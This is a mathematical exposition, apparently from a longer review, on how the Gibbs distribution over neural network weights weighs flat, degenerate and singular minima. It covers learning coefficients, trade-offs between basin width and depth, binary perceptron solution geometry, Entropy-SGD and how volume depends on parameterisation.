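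The a^d calculation therefore becomes a^c for points on Z0, because there is no width to compare along the surface. With c = 60,000, a solution that is one per cent wider than another in every normal direction has 10^259 times the density. Probability also depends on area, which can outweigh this difference. A patch that is 0.1 per cent longer than another in each of the surface's 940,000 dimensions has 10^408 times the area. The Gibbs distribution favours the patches where area times density is largest, and the Hessian at a single solution doesn't determine the size of the patch around it.

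### What counting dimensions can decide

At low temperature, a valley with r flat directions receives more probability than an isolated minimum with the same curvatures in the other d − r directions. In each flat direction, the valley contributes its length ℓ where the isolated minimum contributes a Gaussian factor √(2πT/h). The ratio of their probabilities is therefore a product of r factors of the form ℓ·√(h/(2πT)), which is of order T^(−r/2). At T = 0.0004, with ℓ = h = 1, each flat direction multiplies the ratio by about 20, and ten of them multiply it by about 10^13. As T → 0, the isolated minimum's probability tends to zero. Hwang's theorem generalises this result to minimisers that form several smooth bounded surfaces, where only the surfaces of the highest dimension have any probability in the limit.

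This effect produces the preference for degenerate minima in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, and it favours zero-loss solutions over isolated minima. It does not favour some zero-loss solutions over others, because for typical training targets every piece of Z0 has the same codimension and therefore the same power T^(c/2). The relative probability of these solutions depends instead on the curvature in the normal directions and on any singular points.

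A curve of minima doesn't always take all the probability from an isolated minimum as the temperature T goes to zero. In two dimensions, the line of minima of w1² has mass 1.77·√T per unit length, and the single minimum of w1⁴ + w2⁴ has mass 3.29·√T. The point therefore has the same mass as 1.85 units of the line at any temperature. *Laplace Asymptotics Near Stratified Minimum Sets* (Ievlev, 2026) gives a practical example, inferring the joint angles of a flat three-link robot arm from the position of its tip. One set of exact solutions is a smooth curve, and another is an isolated configuration at the limit of a joint. Their contributions scale with the same power of the noise level, so both keep positive probability as the noise goes to zero. Ievlev's method covers minimum sets made of pieces with different dimensions, provided one can supply the right scaling for each piece.

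### Are bad local minima degenerate too?

The preference for global minimisers over bad local minima depends on the bad minima having fewer flat directions. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks gives bad minima some flat directions, typically one per hidden unit, but these alone are too few to remove the preference. For example, in a network with a million weights and 5,000 hidden units, symmetry gives a bad minimum 5,000 flat directions, while the zero-loss set Z0 has 940,000. If the bad minima had no other flat directions, Z0 would keep an advantage of order T^(−467,500).

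The Hessian gives a better reason for doubt. For squared error it is the sum of two terms,

JᵀJ/n + (1/n) Σ r_i ∇²f_i,

where f_i is the output on example i and r_i is its misfit. At a critical point with positive loss, Σ r_i∇f_i = 0 although the misfits are not all zero. The n gradients are then linearly dependent, and the first term has at most n − 1 positive eigenvalues, fewer than at a smooth point of Z0. The curvature in the other d − n + 1 directions can only come from the second term.

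In a ReLU network, each output is linear in any single weight as long as no unit switches on or off. The diagonal entries of the second term are then zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. If this term contributes positive curvature in some directions, it contributes negative curvature in others, which the first term must outweigh at a minimum. Bad minima could still have hundreds of thousands of small positive curvatures, but this needs justification, which the Bezout argument doesn't give.

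Some theorems go further for networks larger than those in use. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper proves that the squared loss has no isolated local minima if every hidden layer has more units than the number n of training examples. With hidden layers of width q and b outputs, every critical point has at least (q + 1 − n)b zero eigenvalues, while global minimisers have d − bn. The first number is a lower bound, so it doesn't determine how many fewer zero eigenvalues the other critical points have.

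Cooper also finds critical points with more zero eigenvalues than the global minimisers have. In networks with four or more layers of weights and a suitable smooth activation, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and d − 1 zeros on a set of points where the last weight matrix, at least two others and some of the biases are zero. This set has about 2q² fewer dimensions than Z0 when q is large. A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss doesn't rise or fall to second order in that direction, so the number of zero eigenvalues can be much larger than the dimension of the set. Cooper doesn't show that these points are minima, and they may well be saddles.

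### Where the zero-loss set crosses itself

The density det(H⊥)^(−1/2) is infinite wherever the gradients of the outputs are linearly dependent. With target 0 and both weights between −1 and 1, the toy network has loss L = w1²w2². Its solutions lie on the two axes, and the density is infinite only at the origin, where the axes cross.

On the horizontal axis the curvature in the vertical direction is 2w1², so the density is proportional to 1/|w1|. Its integral diverges at the crossing, but only logarithmically. The approximation stops at |w1| ≈ T^(1/4), where the low-loss strips around the two axes merge. Integrating from there outwards and adding up all four arms gives

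M ≈ √(πT) · log(1/T).

To find the share near the crossing, take the square where both weights are at most s in size. Rescaling the weights by s turns its mass into the same integral at temperature T/s⁴. To leading order, the square's share of the total is therefore

1 − 4·log(1/s) / log(1/T).

With s = 0.1 and T = 10^(−8) the share is one half, and the next term in the expansion raises it to 55 per cent. The square contains only 10 per cent of the length of the axes, so the mass does gather at the crossing, but extremely slowly as T falls. At T = 0.0004 the square holds only 11 per cent of the mass, and a share of 90 per cent would require a temperature of about 10^(−40).

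High dimension doesn't speed this up. If the loss is a sum of 100 such terms, each with its own pair of weights, then at T = 10^(−8) about 55 of the pairs are typically near their crossings. The probability that all 100 pairs are near their crossings is about 10^(−26).

Extra width can remove the effect. If the toy network has a second hidden unit, so that f(x; w) = (w1·w2 + w3·w4)·x, and the target is still 0, the solutions form a three-dimensional cone in four-dimensional space, with its singular point at the origin. The density at distance ρ from the origin is still proportional to 1/ρ, but the area of the cone's cross-section at that distance grows as ρ², so the total mass within ρ also grows as ρ². The region within distance 0.1 therefore has 1 per cent of the mass within distance 1, however low the temperature. Probability concentrates near a singular point only if the curvature vanishes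 fast enough to make up for how little of the surface lies near it.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces these separate calculations with one rule. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state it in terms of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume near a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε → 0,

V(ε) ≈ K · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

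where K is a constant, the rational number λ is the learning coefficient and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Averaging V(ε) with weight exp(−ε/T)/T gives the Gibbs mass, which is of order T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1). A smaller λ means a larger mass at low temperature, and a larger m breaks ties.

One way to compute λ and m uses the function ζ(s) = ∫ L(w)^s dw. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), when ζ is extended beyond the values of s where the integral converges, its poles all lie on the negative real axis, and the one closest to zero is at −λ and has order m. For w1²w2² on the box, ζ(s) = 4/(2s + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at −½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. This agrees with the mass √(πT)·log(1/T). Elsewhere on the axes λ is also ½ but m is 1, so the mass near the crossing is larger only by a logarithmic factor.

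For two weights there is also a graphical method. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, plot the powers in each term of the loss as a point in the plane, so that w1²w2⁴ becomes (2, 4). They shade everything above and to the right of these points, fill in the convex hull, and find where the diagonal enters the shaded region. If it enters at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ, provided the polynomial meets a condition that a change of variables can always arrange. Some examples show how differently minima in two dimensions can behave:

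| Loss near the minimum | Set of minimisers | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | point | 1 | 1 |
| w1² | line | 1/2 | 1 |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | point | 1/2 | 1 |
| w1²w2² | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 |
| (w1² − w2³)² | curve with a cusp | 5/12 | 1 |
| w1²w2⁴ | two crossing lines | 1/4 | 1 |

The advantage of the cusp, a sharp point on a curve, grows as a power of 1/T, whereas that of the crossing in w1²w2² grows only logarithmically. The cusp's advantage over a smooth stretch of the same curve is of order T^(−1/12), which is only about 5 at T = 10^(−8). But learning coefficients add when the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, so a thousand independent cusps would have an advantage of about T^(−83). Singularities of this kind could matter a great deal in high dimensions, if networks have them.

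Exact values of λ are known for few models with more than two weights. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list deep linear networks, restricted Boltzmann machines and a few others. For some three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) obtains upper bounds by calculating λ on only part of the neighbourhood of a solution. Leaving out the rest cannot increase the volume, so it cannot lower λ. Larger models don't always have a larger λ. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that λ can fall as they add layers to a small polynomial network that reuses the same two weights.

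### Which loss the coefficient describes

With a fixed training set and typical targets, Z0 has no singular points. Then V(ε) grows as ε^(c/2), so λ is c/2 and m is 1 at every zero-loss solution. With c = 60,000 constraints, for example, λ is 30,000. Since λ carries the same information as the dimension count, it ranks these solutions no better than that count did.

Singular geometry can still affect the Gibbs distribution at a positive temperature. Changing the toy target from 0 to 0.001 removes the crossing but changes the loss near the origin by only about 10^(−6). At a temperature well above that, the Gibbs distribution is almost the same for both targets. A network whose solutions nearly cross could therefore behave as if they did, until the temperature became low enough for the difference to matter.

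Singular learning theory mostly concerns a different loss, the average over all possible data. Its main result describes Bayesian inference, where the weights have density proportional to exp(−nL(w)) times a prior. This is a Gibbs distribution with T = 1/n. The local free energy that *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives, in units of T, is

n·L(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n,

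plus a term that stays bounded. More data here lowers the temperature and adds constraints at the same time. The coefficient is d/2 if the loss is quadratic in every direction, as in classical statistics, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives d/2 as an upper limit for singular models such as neural networks.

We should expect singular points in this setting. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies two-layer networks with more units than they need to represent the true function, trained on unlimited data. For suitable smooth activations, the zero-loss set is a connected union of flat subspaces, so the subspaces must meet, and the set is singular where they do. Cooper's theorem doesn't apply because there are more equations than weights, and because a smaller network can produce all the target values, which makes them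 far from typical.

The coefficient λ leaves out the constant K, which is a serious omission at fixed temperature. At T = 0.0004, a difference of 1 in λ changes the mass by a factor of 2,500. A one per cent difference in width across about 790 directions has the same effect, but it changes only K. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume itself rather than its exponent. The advantage of λ over volume is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove.

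Lau and colleagues also devised a way to estimate λ for large networks. At low temperature, the average loss under the Gibbs distribution exceeds its minimum by about λT. They therefore run noisy gradient descent close to the trained weights, measure the average rise in the loss and divide by T. They use T = (log n)/n, which is about 0.0002 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge.

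When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, their estimates of λ fell and test accuracy rose as they raised the learning rate, reduced the batch size or increased the momentum. A preference for minima of low free energy would not produce this trend. Most of the runs had reached a training loss near zero, so their minima were about equally deep. Among such minima, the Gibbs distribution favours a small λ more strongly at lower temperatures, but a higher learning rate and a smaller batch both raise the temperature. If λ is the same at all of them, temperature makes no difference. Stronger noise may simply have moved the weights further in the time available, so the trend may reflect how training proceeds rather than where it would settle in the long run.

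## When depth, width and number of minima pull apart

Ranking minima by width works only when they all have the same loss. When the losses differ, a minimum's probability under the Gibbs distribution depends on both its depth and its width, and in a million dimensions a slightly greater width can outweigh a much higher loss. The number of minima matters too, because many narrow minima can together have more probability than a few wide ones.

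### How much loss a wider basin can make up for

Take two basins of the same shape, one of them a times as wide as the other in every direction, and suppose the bottom of the wide basin lies higher by ΔL. The extra width multiplies its mass by a^d and the extra loss multiplies it by exp(−ΔL/T), so

M_wide / M_narrow = a^d · exp(−ΔL/T).

The wide basin therefore holds more probability whenever

ΔL < T · d · ln a.

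With d = 10^6 and a = 1.01, the product d·ln a is about 9,950, so the threshold is about 1 at T = 10^(−4) and about 0.01 at T = 10^(−6). A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. At T = 10^(−4), a basin that is one per cent wider has more Gibbs probability even if its loss is higher by more than 40 per cent of that amount. A basin that is 2.4 per cent wider has more probability even if its networks do no better than guessing.

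The mass shifts abruptly from the wide basin to the narrow one as ΔL increases. At T = 10^(−4), the wide basin has about e^50 times the mass of the narrow one when ΔL is 0.99, but about e^(−50) times its mass when ΔL is 1.00.

These figures assume that one basin is wider in every direction. In general, the threshold is T times the logarithm of the volume ratio. If the widths differ by one per cent at random, with either sign, this logarithm is typically around 10 in a million dimensions, and the threshold at T = 10^(−4) falls to 0.001. The same volume ratio determines how strongly wide minima are preferred among zero-loss solutions, so anyone who relies on a huge volume effect there can't treat it as negligible when the losses differ.

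### Typical weights are not at the bottom

The loss at the bottom of a basin is also a poor guide to the loss of typical weights there. Suppose the loss is quadratic near a minimum, and consider one direction with curvature h. The displacement v in that direction is Gaussian with variance T/h, so its average contribution to the loss is

½ · h · (T/h) = T/2.

With c curved directions, the average excess over the minimum loss is cT/2, however steep those directions are. A steeper direction raises the loss more for a given displacement but also keeps the displacement smaller, and the two effects cancel. Physicists call this equipartition. At a singular point, the average excess is about λT, a rule that Lau and colleagues use to estimate λ.

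With a million curved directions and T = 10^(−4), the average excess is 50 and its standard deviation, T√(c/2), is only 0.07. If all the curvatures are 1, typical weights lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 10 from the minimum.

Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, work out how rare low-loss weights are under the Gibbs distribution. For a loss with a single quadratic global minimum and low T, the probability that the excess is below a small value ε is about

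(ε/T)^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For a quadratic loss in two dimensions, 63 per cent of the probability lies within T of the minimum loss. In 100 dimensions the share is about 10^(−65).

By equipartition, the loss in either basin averages dT/2 above its minimum. For a = 1.01, the threshold T·d·ln a is only 2 per cent of that excess. So if a one per cent advantage in width can make up for a difference in depth ΔL, the typical loss in either basin is at least 50ΔL above its minimum.

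Equipartition can also show that an assumed temperature is too high. Consider a network with one output, targets of ±1 and 60,000 examples, so c is 60,000. At T = 10^(−4), equipartition gives an average loss of 3 near the zero-loss set, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only ½. The quadratic approximation must therefore have failed, and typical Gibbs weights at this temperature don't fit the data.

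### What counts as a low temperature

For fixed d, the ratio a^d·exp(−ΔL/T) goes to zero as T → 0, so the deeper basin ends up with all the probability, however narrow it is. But if T is fixed and d → ∞, the ratio goes to infinity and all the probability goes to the wider basin, however shallow it is. The two limits don't commute, so knowing that the dimension is high and the temperature is low isn't enough to tell which basin is more probable. If T = θ/d with θ fixed, the deeper basin is more probable when θ is below ΔL/ln a, and the wider one is when θ is above it. For ΔL = 0.01 and a = 1.01, this threshold is θ ≈ 1, so the temperature has to be below about 1/d to favour the deeper basin.

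Physicists rarely meet this problem, because a physical system's energy usually grows with its size, as its entropy does. But the training loss is an average over examples, so it stays near 1 as the network grows, while the logarithm of a volume grows with d.

Formulas for the limit T → 0 can omit factors that grow rapidly with dimension. Kontoyiannis and Meyn study a search that draws independent samples from the Gibbs distribution and keeps the best. At a fixed temperature, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the lowest loss grows as ε^(−d/2). With T = ε^(1−2/d), it grows only as 1/ε in any dimension, but this rate is multiplied by Γ(d/2 + 1), which is about 3×10^64 for d = 100. A cruder low-temperature approximation leaves this factor out.

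For SGD, the relevant product is dT. If σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient in one direction, then T = ησ²/(2B) and dT = η(dσ²)/(2B), where dσ² is the total variance over all directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128, σ² = 1 and a million dimensions, dT is about 390, which is far from low. If the total variance is instead 100, dT is about 0.04, and a one per cent advantage in width makes up for a loss difference of 0.0004. So even with Langevin noise, we can't tell from T alone whether depth or width dominates.

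Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for a trade-off between loss and entropy in real training. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at many fixed learning rates, keeping the weights on a sphere. An 8-channel network was too small to fit the data, and its final loss and the spread of its weights both increased with the learning rate. A 64-channel network, which was large enough to fit the data, behaved the same way at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy both kept falling. The temperature, which they define as the change in loss per unit change in entropy, decayed towards zero.

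This suggests that a large network trained at a small learning rate can gain entropy without increasing its loss. But the entropy estimate uses 1,000 points from a stretch of a single run. It measures how far the weights move within one region, so it can't show how often separate runs would end in a deep basin rather than a wide one.

### Does it help that no loss is below zero?

Zhang and colleagues partly address this in a footnote, where they write that, given a zero-loss minimiser, "there is no other minimizer that has smaller volume AND is deeper". This is true, since the loss can't be negative. But the footnote doesn't rule out a shallower minimiser with a *larger* volume, which could be favoured instead. Only their unproved assumption that deeper minima have broader basins would rule that out.

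Zero-loss minima all have the same loss, so ΔL is zero and the problem doesn't arise among them. For comparisons with higher-loss minima, a better defence is that the zero-loss set probably has far more flat directions. A higher-loss minimum could offset this only by being much wider in its non-flat directions.

But even that defence is only about minima, and the Gibbs distribution can favour a region that contains no minimum at all. Suppose the weights are confined to a box. A fraction p of the box fits a ten-class data set with almost no loss, and nearly all the rest does no better than guessing. The fitting region holds more probability only if

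T < ln 10 / ln(1/p).

If weights drawn at random fitted the labels no more often than independent guesses would, p would be 10^(−n) and the condition would become T < 1/n. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this limit is 2×10^(−5). Real labels have patterns that may make them easier to fit, which would raise the limit. If p were 10^(−5,000), for instance, it would be 2×10^(−4). Above the limit, typical weights drawn from the Gibbs distribution fit the labels no better than guessing, even if every minimum in the box has zero loss.

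### Volume times count

If all the minima are equally deep and one is a times as wide in every direction as each of N narrow ones, the narrow ones together hold more probability when N is greater than a^d. For a = 1.01 and a million dimensions, this takes more than 10^4321 narrow minima. A network could have that many, since 14,400 independent choices between two options would produce them, which is fewer than one choice for every 69 weights.

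For a class of minima with loss L, volume V each and number N, the free energy is

L − T(log V + log N).

The Gibbs distribution favours the class for which this quantity is lowest, and log N can grow in proportion to d, just as log V does. So we can't tell which kind of minimum a typical Gibbs sample will be in just from knowing that a wide minimum is more probable than any single narrow one. On a smooth, connected zero-loss set, there are no separate minima to count, so the surface area with a given curvature takes the place of N.

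### The binary perceptron

Physicists and mathematicians have analysed the binary perceptron, a model in which the number of minima matters more than their width. It is a single artificial neuron with a vector w of d weights, each +1 or −1, and it classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. The task is to fit n random inputs with random labels, and the ratio α = n/d is called the constraint density. The Hamming distance between two weight settings is the number of weights in which they differ. A wide solution is one with many other solutions a small Hamming distance away.

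Each random example rules out half of all weight settings, so on average 2^(d−n) of the 2^d settings fit the data. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions exist only up to α ≈ 0.833, and mathematicians have since proved it. The average stays above one until α = 1 because a few exceptionally easy data sets inflate it.

Below this limit there are exponentially many solutions, and almost all of them are isolated. Huang and Kabashima reached this conclusion in 2014 by calculating how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, proved it for a symmetric version of the model, in which |w·x| must stay below a bound. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved it for the original model at every α above zero. With high probability, all but a fraction e^(−C√d) of the solutions have no other solution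 within a Hamming distance of δd, where C and δ are positive constants that depend on α.

Gong and Li's argument shows why this happens even with few examples. The sum w·x typically has size √d, so with n proportional to d, about √d of the examples have sums close enough to zero that changing one weight could flip their sign. Each of these has a fair chance of being misclassified after the change, so the probability that all of them stay correctly classified is only about e^(−C√d). There are only d single weights to change, which is too few to make up for this. When k weights change, the probability falls to about e^(−C√(dk)), and the number of ways to choose the k weights grows too slowly to compensate until k is a fixed fraction of d.

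If the loss is the fraction of examples misclassified, the Gibbs distribution at zero temperature is uniform over the solutions, and a typical sample is an isolated solution, the narrowest kind possible. In *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) calculated that isolated configurations also dominate the Gibbs distribution at every finite temperature. They define energy as the total number of errors, which grows with the system, so a fixed temperature in their units corresponds to a T of order 1/n here.

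This result depends strongly on the form of the loss. Malatesta and colleagues trace the isolation to the sudden jump in the loss when an example changes from right to wrong. They also consider a penalty equal to the size of the violation raised to a power γ. With this penalty, isolated configurations still dominate at low enough temperatures when γ is below ½, but only at zero temperature when γ is above ½. The losses used to train real networks are mostly smoother, so we shouldn't assume extreme isolation at positive temperature for them. These calculations use the replica method, a technique from physics that is often accurate but isn't a proof.

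### Why working algorithms find wide solutions anyway

Efficient algorithms solve the binary perceptron at moderate densities, even though isolated solutions ought to be very hard to find, because nothing nearby indicates that a search is getting closer. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) reports that a recent algorithm, which sets weights one at a time and never revises them, provably succeeds for every α below 0.327.

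In 2015, Baldassi, Ingrosso and three co-authors proposed that such algorithms find a different kind of solution. They calculated that, alongside the isolated majority, there are rare dense regions that hold an exponentially small share of all solutions. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) describes the densest regions as so full that, at finite size, nearly every setting in them is a solution. In *Binary perceptron* (2021), Abbe, Li and Sly proved part of this picture. They showed that, at low constraint density, a rare connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability.

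Recent proofs also support the claim that algorithms miss isolated solutions, which are the majority. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) covers stable algorithms, whose output barely changes when the data change slightly. If such an algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that the solution is isolated goes to zero. A stable algorithm that often fails might still return isolated solutions with a probability of up to about 0.84.

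Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for algorithms that fix the weights one by one. At any density, the probability that such an algorithm returns an isolated solution goes to zero, however much computing time it uses. Near the end of a run, the weights already fixed can be completed to at most one isolated solution. To return that solution, the algorithm must set each of the last few weights correctly before it has read the data for the weights that follow, and Li and Schoenbach show that it almost never does.

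Finding SGD in a wide minimum is not, on its own, evidence that it samples from the Gibbs distribution, although this is a common inference. In the binary perceptron, the Gibbs distribution gives narrow solutions, and the algorithms find wide ones because they are not sampling from it.

### Local entropy

Baldassi and his co-authors changed the distribution to find the dense regions by calculation. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) review the method in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*. Let N(w) be the number of solutions at a chosen distance from a solution w. Instead of weighting all solutions equally, the method weights each in proportion to N(w)^y. The distribution is uniform at y = 0 and shifts towards solutions with many neighbours as y grows. The local entropy is (1/d) log N(w).

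With y set as high as their approximation allows, they found dense regions at every density where solutions exist. Above a certain density, the local entropy falls over part of the range of distances instead of rising steadily. They interpret this as the dense region breaking into separate pieces, and conjecture that even good algorithms fail beyond that point. Malatesta and colleagues estimated the break-up densities using a different method. They also studied a version in which a "teacher", a hidden binary perceptron, sets the labels.

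| Constraint density α | Random labels | Labels from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Dense region breaks up (2015 estimate) | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Dense region breaks up (Malatesta and colleagues) | 0.784 | 1.154 |
| No solutions left, other than the teacher | 0.833 | 1.25 |

In the teacher version, one can also measure how well a solution predicts new labels. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that solutions in dense regions make significantly fewer errors on new data than typical solutions. This fits the usual argument for wide minima, except that the good solutions are a tiny minority.

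In the teacher version, the deepest minimum and the widest region are also different when α is between 1.25 and 1.49. In this range, the teacher is the only setting with no training errors, and no known efficient algorithm recovers it. Malatesta and colleagues found that a wide region of settings with a few training errors persists throughout the range. A message-passing algorithm, which updates estimates of the separate weights until they agree, reached this region at positive temperature, and the weights it found predicted new labels well.

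### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, carried local entropy over to deep networks with continuous weights. They had examined a small network for handwritten digits, with about 47,000 weights. At the point where training ended, about 94 per cent of the Hessian's eigenvalues were below 10^(−4) in size, while the largest was almost 40. They designed an algorithm that looks for such flat regions on purpose. In place of minimising L(w), it maximises

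F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

This is the logarithm of the Gibbs mass near w at T = 1, weighted by a Gaussian window centred on w. The parameter γ, which they call the scope, sets the window's width. When γ is large, the window is narrow and F follows −L, so only depth matters. When γ is very small, the window covers the whole weight space and F is almost constant.

The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position under the windowed Gibbs distribution. Each update therefore moves w towards the centre of the low-loss region around it. An inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps estimates ⟨w′⟩, and an outer loop updates w. With so few steps in such a large space, the estimate can be only rough. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the method resembles SGD with averaged weights.

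For a quadratic basin with curvatures h_i and lowest loss L_min, the integral gives a highest value of F equal to −L_min − ½ Σ ln(h_i + γ), plus a constant. A shallower basin with curvatures h_i′ therefore beats a deeper one with curvatures h_i if

ΔL < ½ Σ ln[(h_i + γ)/(h_i′ + γ)].

Entropy-SGD makes the earlier trade-off between loss and width by design, at T = 1 and with γ limiting the effect of width. In a million dimensions, a basin with curvatures of 1 is one per cent wider in every direction than a basin with curvatures of 1.0201. Without a window, the narrower basin's loss would have to be 9,950 lower for the two to have equal weight. With γ = 10,000, it would have to be only about 1 lower. Chaudhari and colleagues say that F favours wide minima even when they are much shallower than the global minimum.

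Maximising F also removes the effect of the number of minima. It compares one location with another, so it doesn't matter how many narrow minima there are elsewhere. If we instead *sampled* w with probability proportional to exp(F), we would get an ordinary Gibbs sample with Gaussian noise added, and a large population of narrow minima would keep its share of the probability. Maximising local entropy differs from the volume argument in this respect, although both reward width.

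Chaudhari and colleagues report that their method generalises about as well as SGD on image and text tasks and trains recurrent networks about twice as fast. These results show that the method is practical, but not whether SGD already has the same bias.

### Do continuous weights change the picture?

A continuous weight can move by a tiny amount, whereas flipping a binary weight is a large change. A continuous solution that satisfies all its constraints with room to spare therefore always has other solutions next to it, so it can't be isolated the way a binary solution can. Narrow continuous solutions could still outnumber wide ones.

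Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, studied a perceptron with continuous weights on a sphere. For every example, w·x/√d must exceed a negative number κ, which makes the set of solutions non-convex. As in the binary model, very wide and flat solutions exist but are a minority. Typical solutions form nested clusters of many sizes. In numerical experiments, the usual training algorithms tended to end in the wide regions when these existed.

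Unlike the binary model, the continuous model doesn't become hard when the wide regions break up at high constraint density. The remaining solutions still have many others around them at every distance, and algorithms seem to find solutions up to the density where none are left. So wide regions attract algorithms in this model, but the algorithms don't depend on them. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* cites similar calculations for continuous networks with one and two layers, in which rare, extremely wide minima coexist with far more numerous narrow ones.

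Adding more weights isn't always enough to make the Gibbs distribution concentrate on wide solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and trainable binary weights in the second. With too few weights, the network can't fit the data. With somewhat more, solutions exist but algorithms fail to find them. With enough weights, a connected dense region appears and learning becomes easy. Even then, exponentially many isolated solutions that predict poorly dominate the uniform distribution over solutions. The trained weights are binary, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks.

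The evidence on deep networks with continuous weights is less direct. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured the curvature along low-loss paths between pairs of trained solutions and found that it rises away from the endpoints, so the trained networks are in flatter regions than the paths between them. But the comparison covers only selected paths, and SGD produced their endpoints. It therefore gives little information about how much of the zero-loss set is flat, which one would need to know to predict a typical Gibbs sample.

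The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) nevertheless interprets SGD as biased towards regions of high local entropy, even where these are not global minima. This claim differs from that of Zhang and colleagues because it replaces the Gibbs distribution with one that gives dense regions extra weight. The review attributes the bias to SGD's uneven noise, which Langevin dynamics leaves out.

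## How volume depends on the choice of coordinates and bounds

Comparing basins by volume requires a way to measure volume in weight space. The usual measure defines the volume of a small box as the product of its side lengths, with every weight on the same scale. This measure depends on how the network is parameterised, so parameterising the same functions differently can give them very different volumes.

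### Rescaling a ReLU network

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, you can multiply all the first-layer weights by a positive number α and divide all the second-layer weights by α without changing any output. Dinh et al. used this rescaling symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to change the flatness of a minimum at will.

The rescaling divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second layer by α², and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. If the layers have d1 and d2 weights, it also maps a small region around the minimum to a region with the same losses and α^(d1−d2) times the volume. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. With α = 1.01, the rescaling leaves the function the network computes unchanged but multiplies the volume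 by about 10^334.

A suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and therefore the trace, arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, this works for many eigenvalues at once. If the Hessian has rank 60,000 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, Dinh and colleagues' theorem shows that at least 59,000 eigenvalues can all be made to exceed any chosen value.

They also measure flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum whose layers are both nonzero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure. The low-loss band around the toy network's hyperbola w1·w2 = 1 also has infinite area, for the same reason that its Gibbs mass is infinite.

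The rescaling argument rules out using the curvature at a single point to predict generalisation. It is a weaker objection to the Gibbs calculation, which adds up the mass of all the rescaled copies of a function, both sharp and flat. The problem for the Gibbs calculation is that this sum can be infinite.

Zhang and colleagues reply that minima that are flat in all weights, "if they exist, cannot be transformed in sharp minima". This is correct for curvature, since rescaling a Hessian of zeros gives zeros. But rescaling can make a flat region arbitrarily narrow in one layer. Minima that are flat in all weights also hardly ever exist at zero loss. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1 + δ multiplies every output by (1 + δ)^k, so a network that fitted its targets exactly no longer fits any nonzero target. The curvature along this direction is k² times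 the mean squared target, divided by |w|², so it is zero only if all the targets are zero.

### Changing coordinates

A change of coordinates gives every point w in weight space a new label u = φ(w), where φ is smooth and invertible, whereas the rescaling example compares two points in one weight space. Relabelling alone changes no probabilities. The density is multiplied by 1/|det J|, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to w. This factor exactly compensates for the stretching of volumes, so any set of functions is as probable as before. *Covariant Non-equilibrium Thermodynamics from Ito-Langevin Dynamics* (2021) states that the Gibbs factor transforms as a density, not as a scalar.

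Running Langevin dynamics in the new coordinates is a different matter. Its noise is now equally strong in every direction of u, so its stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/T) per unit volume of u. Converted back to the old weights, this becomes

exp(−L(w)/T) · |det J(w)|,

which is a different Gibbs distribution unless det J is constant.

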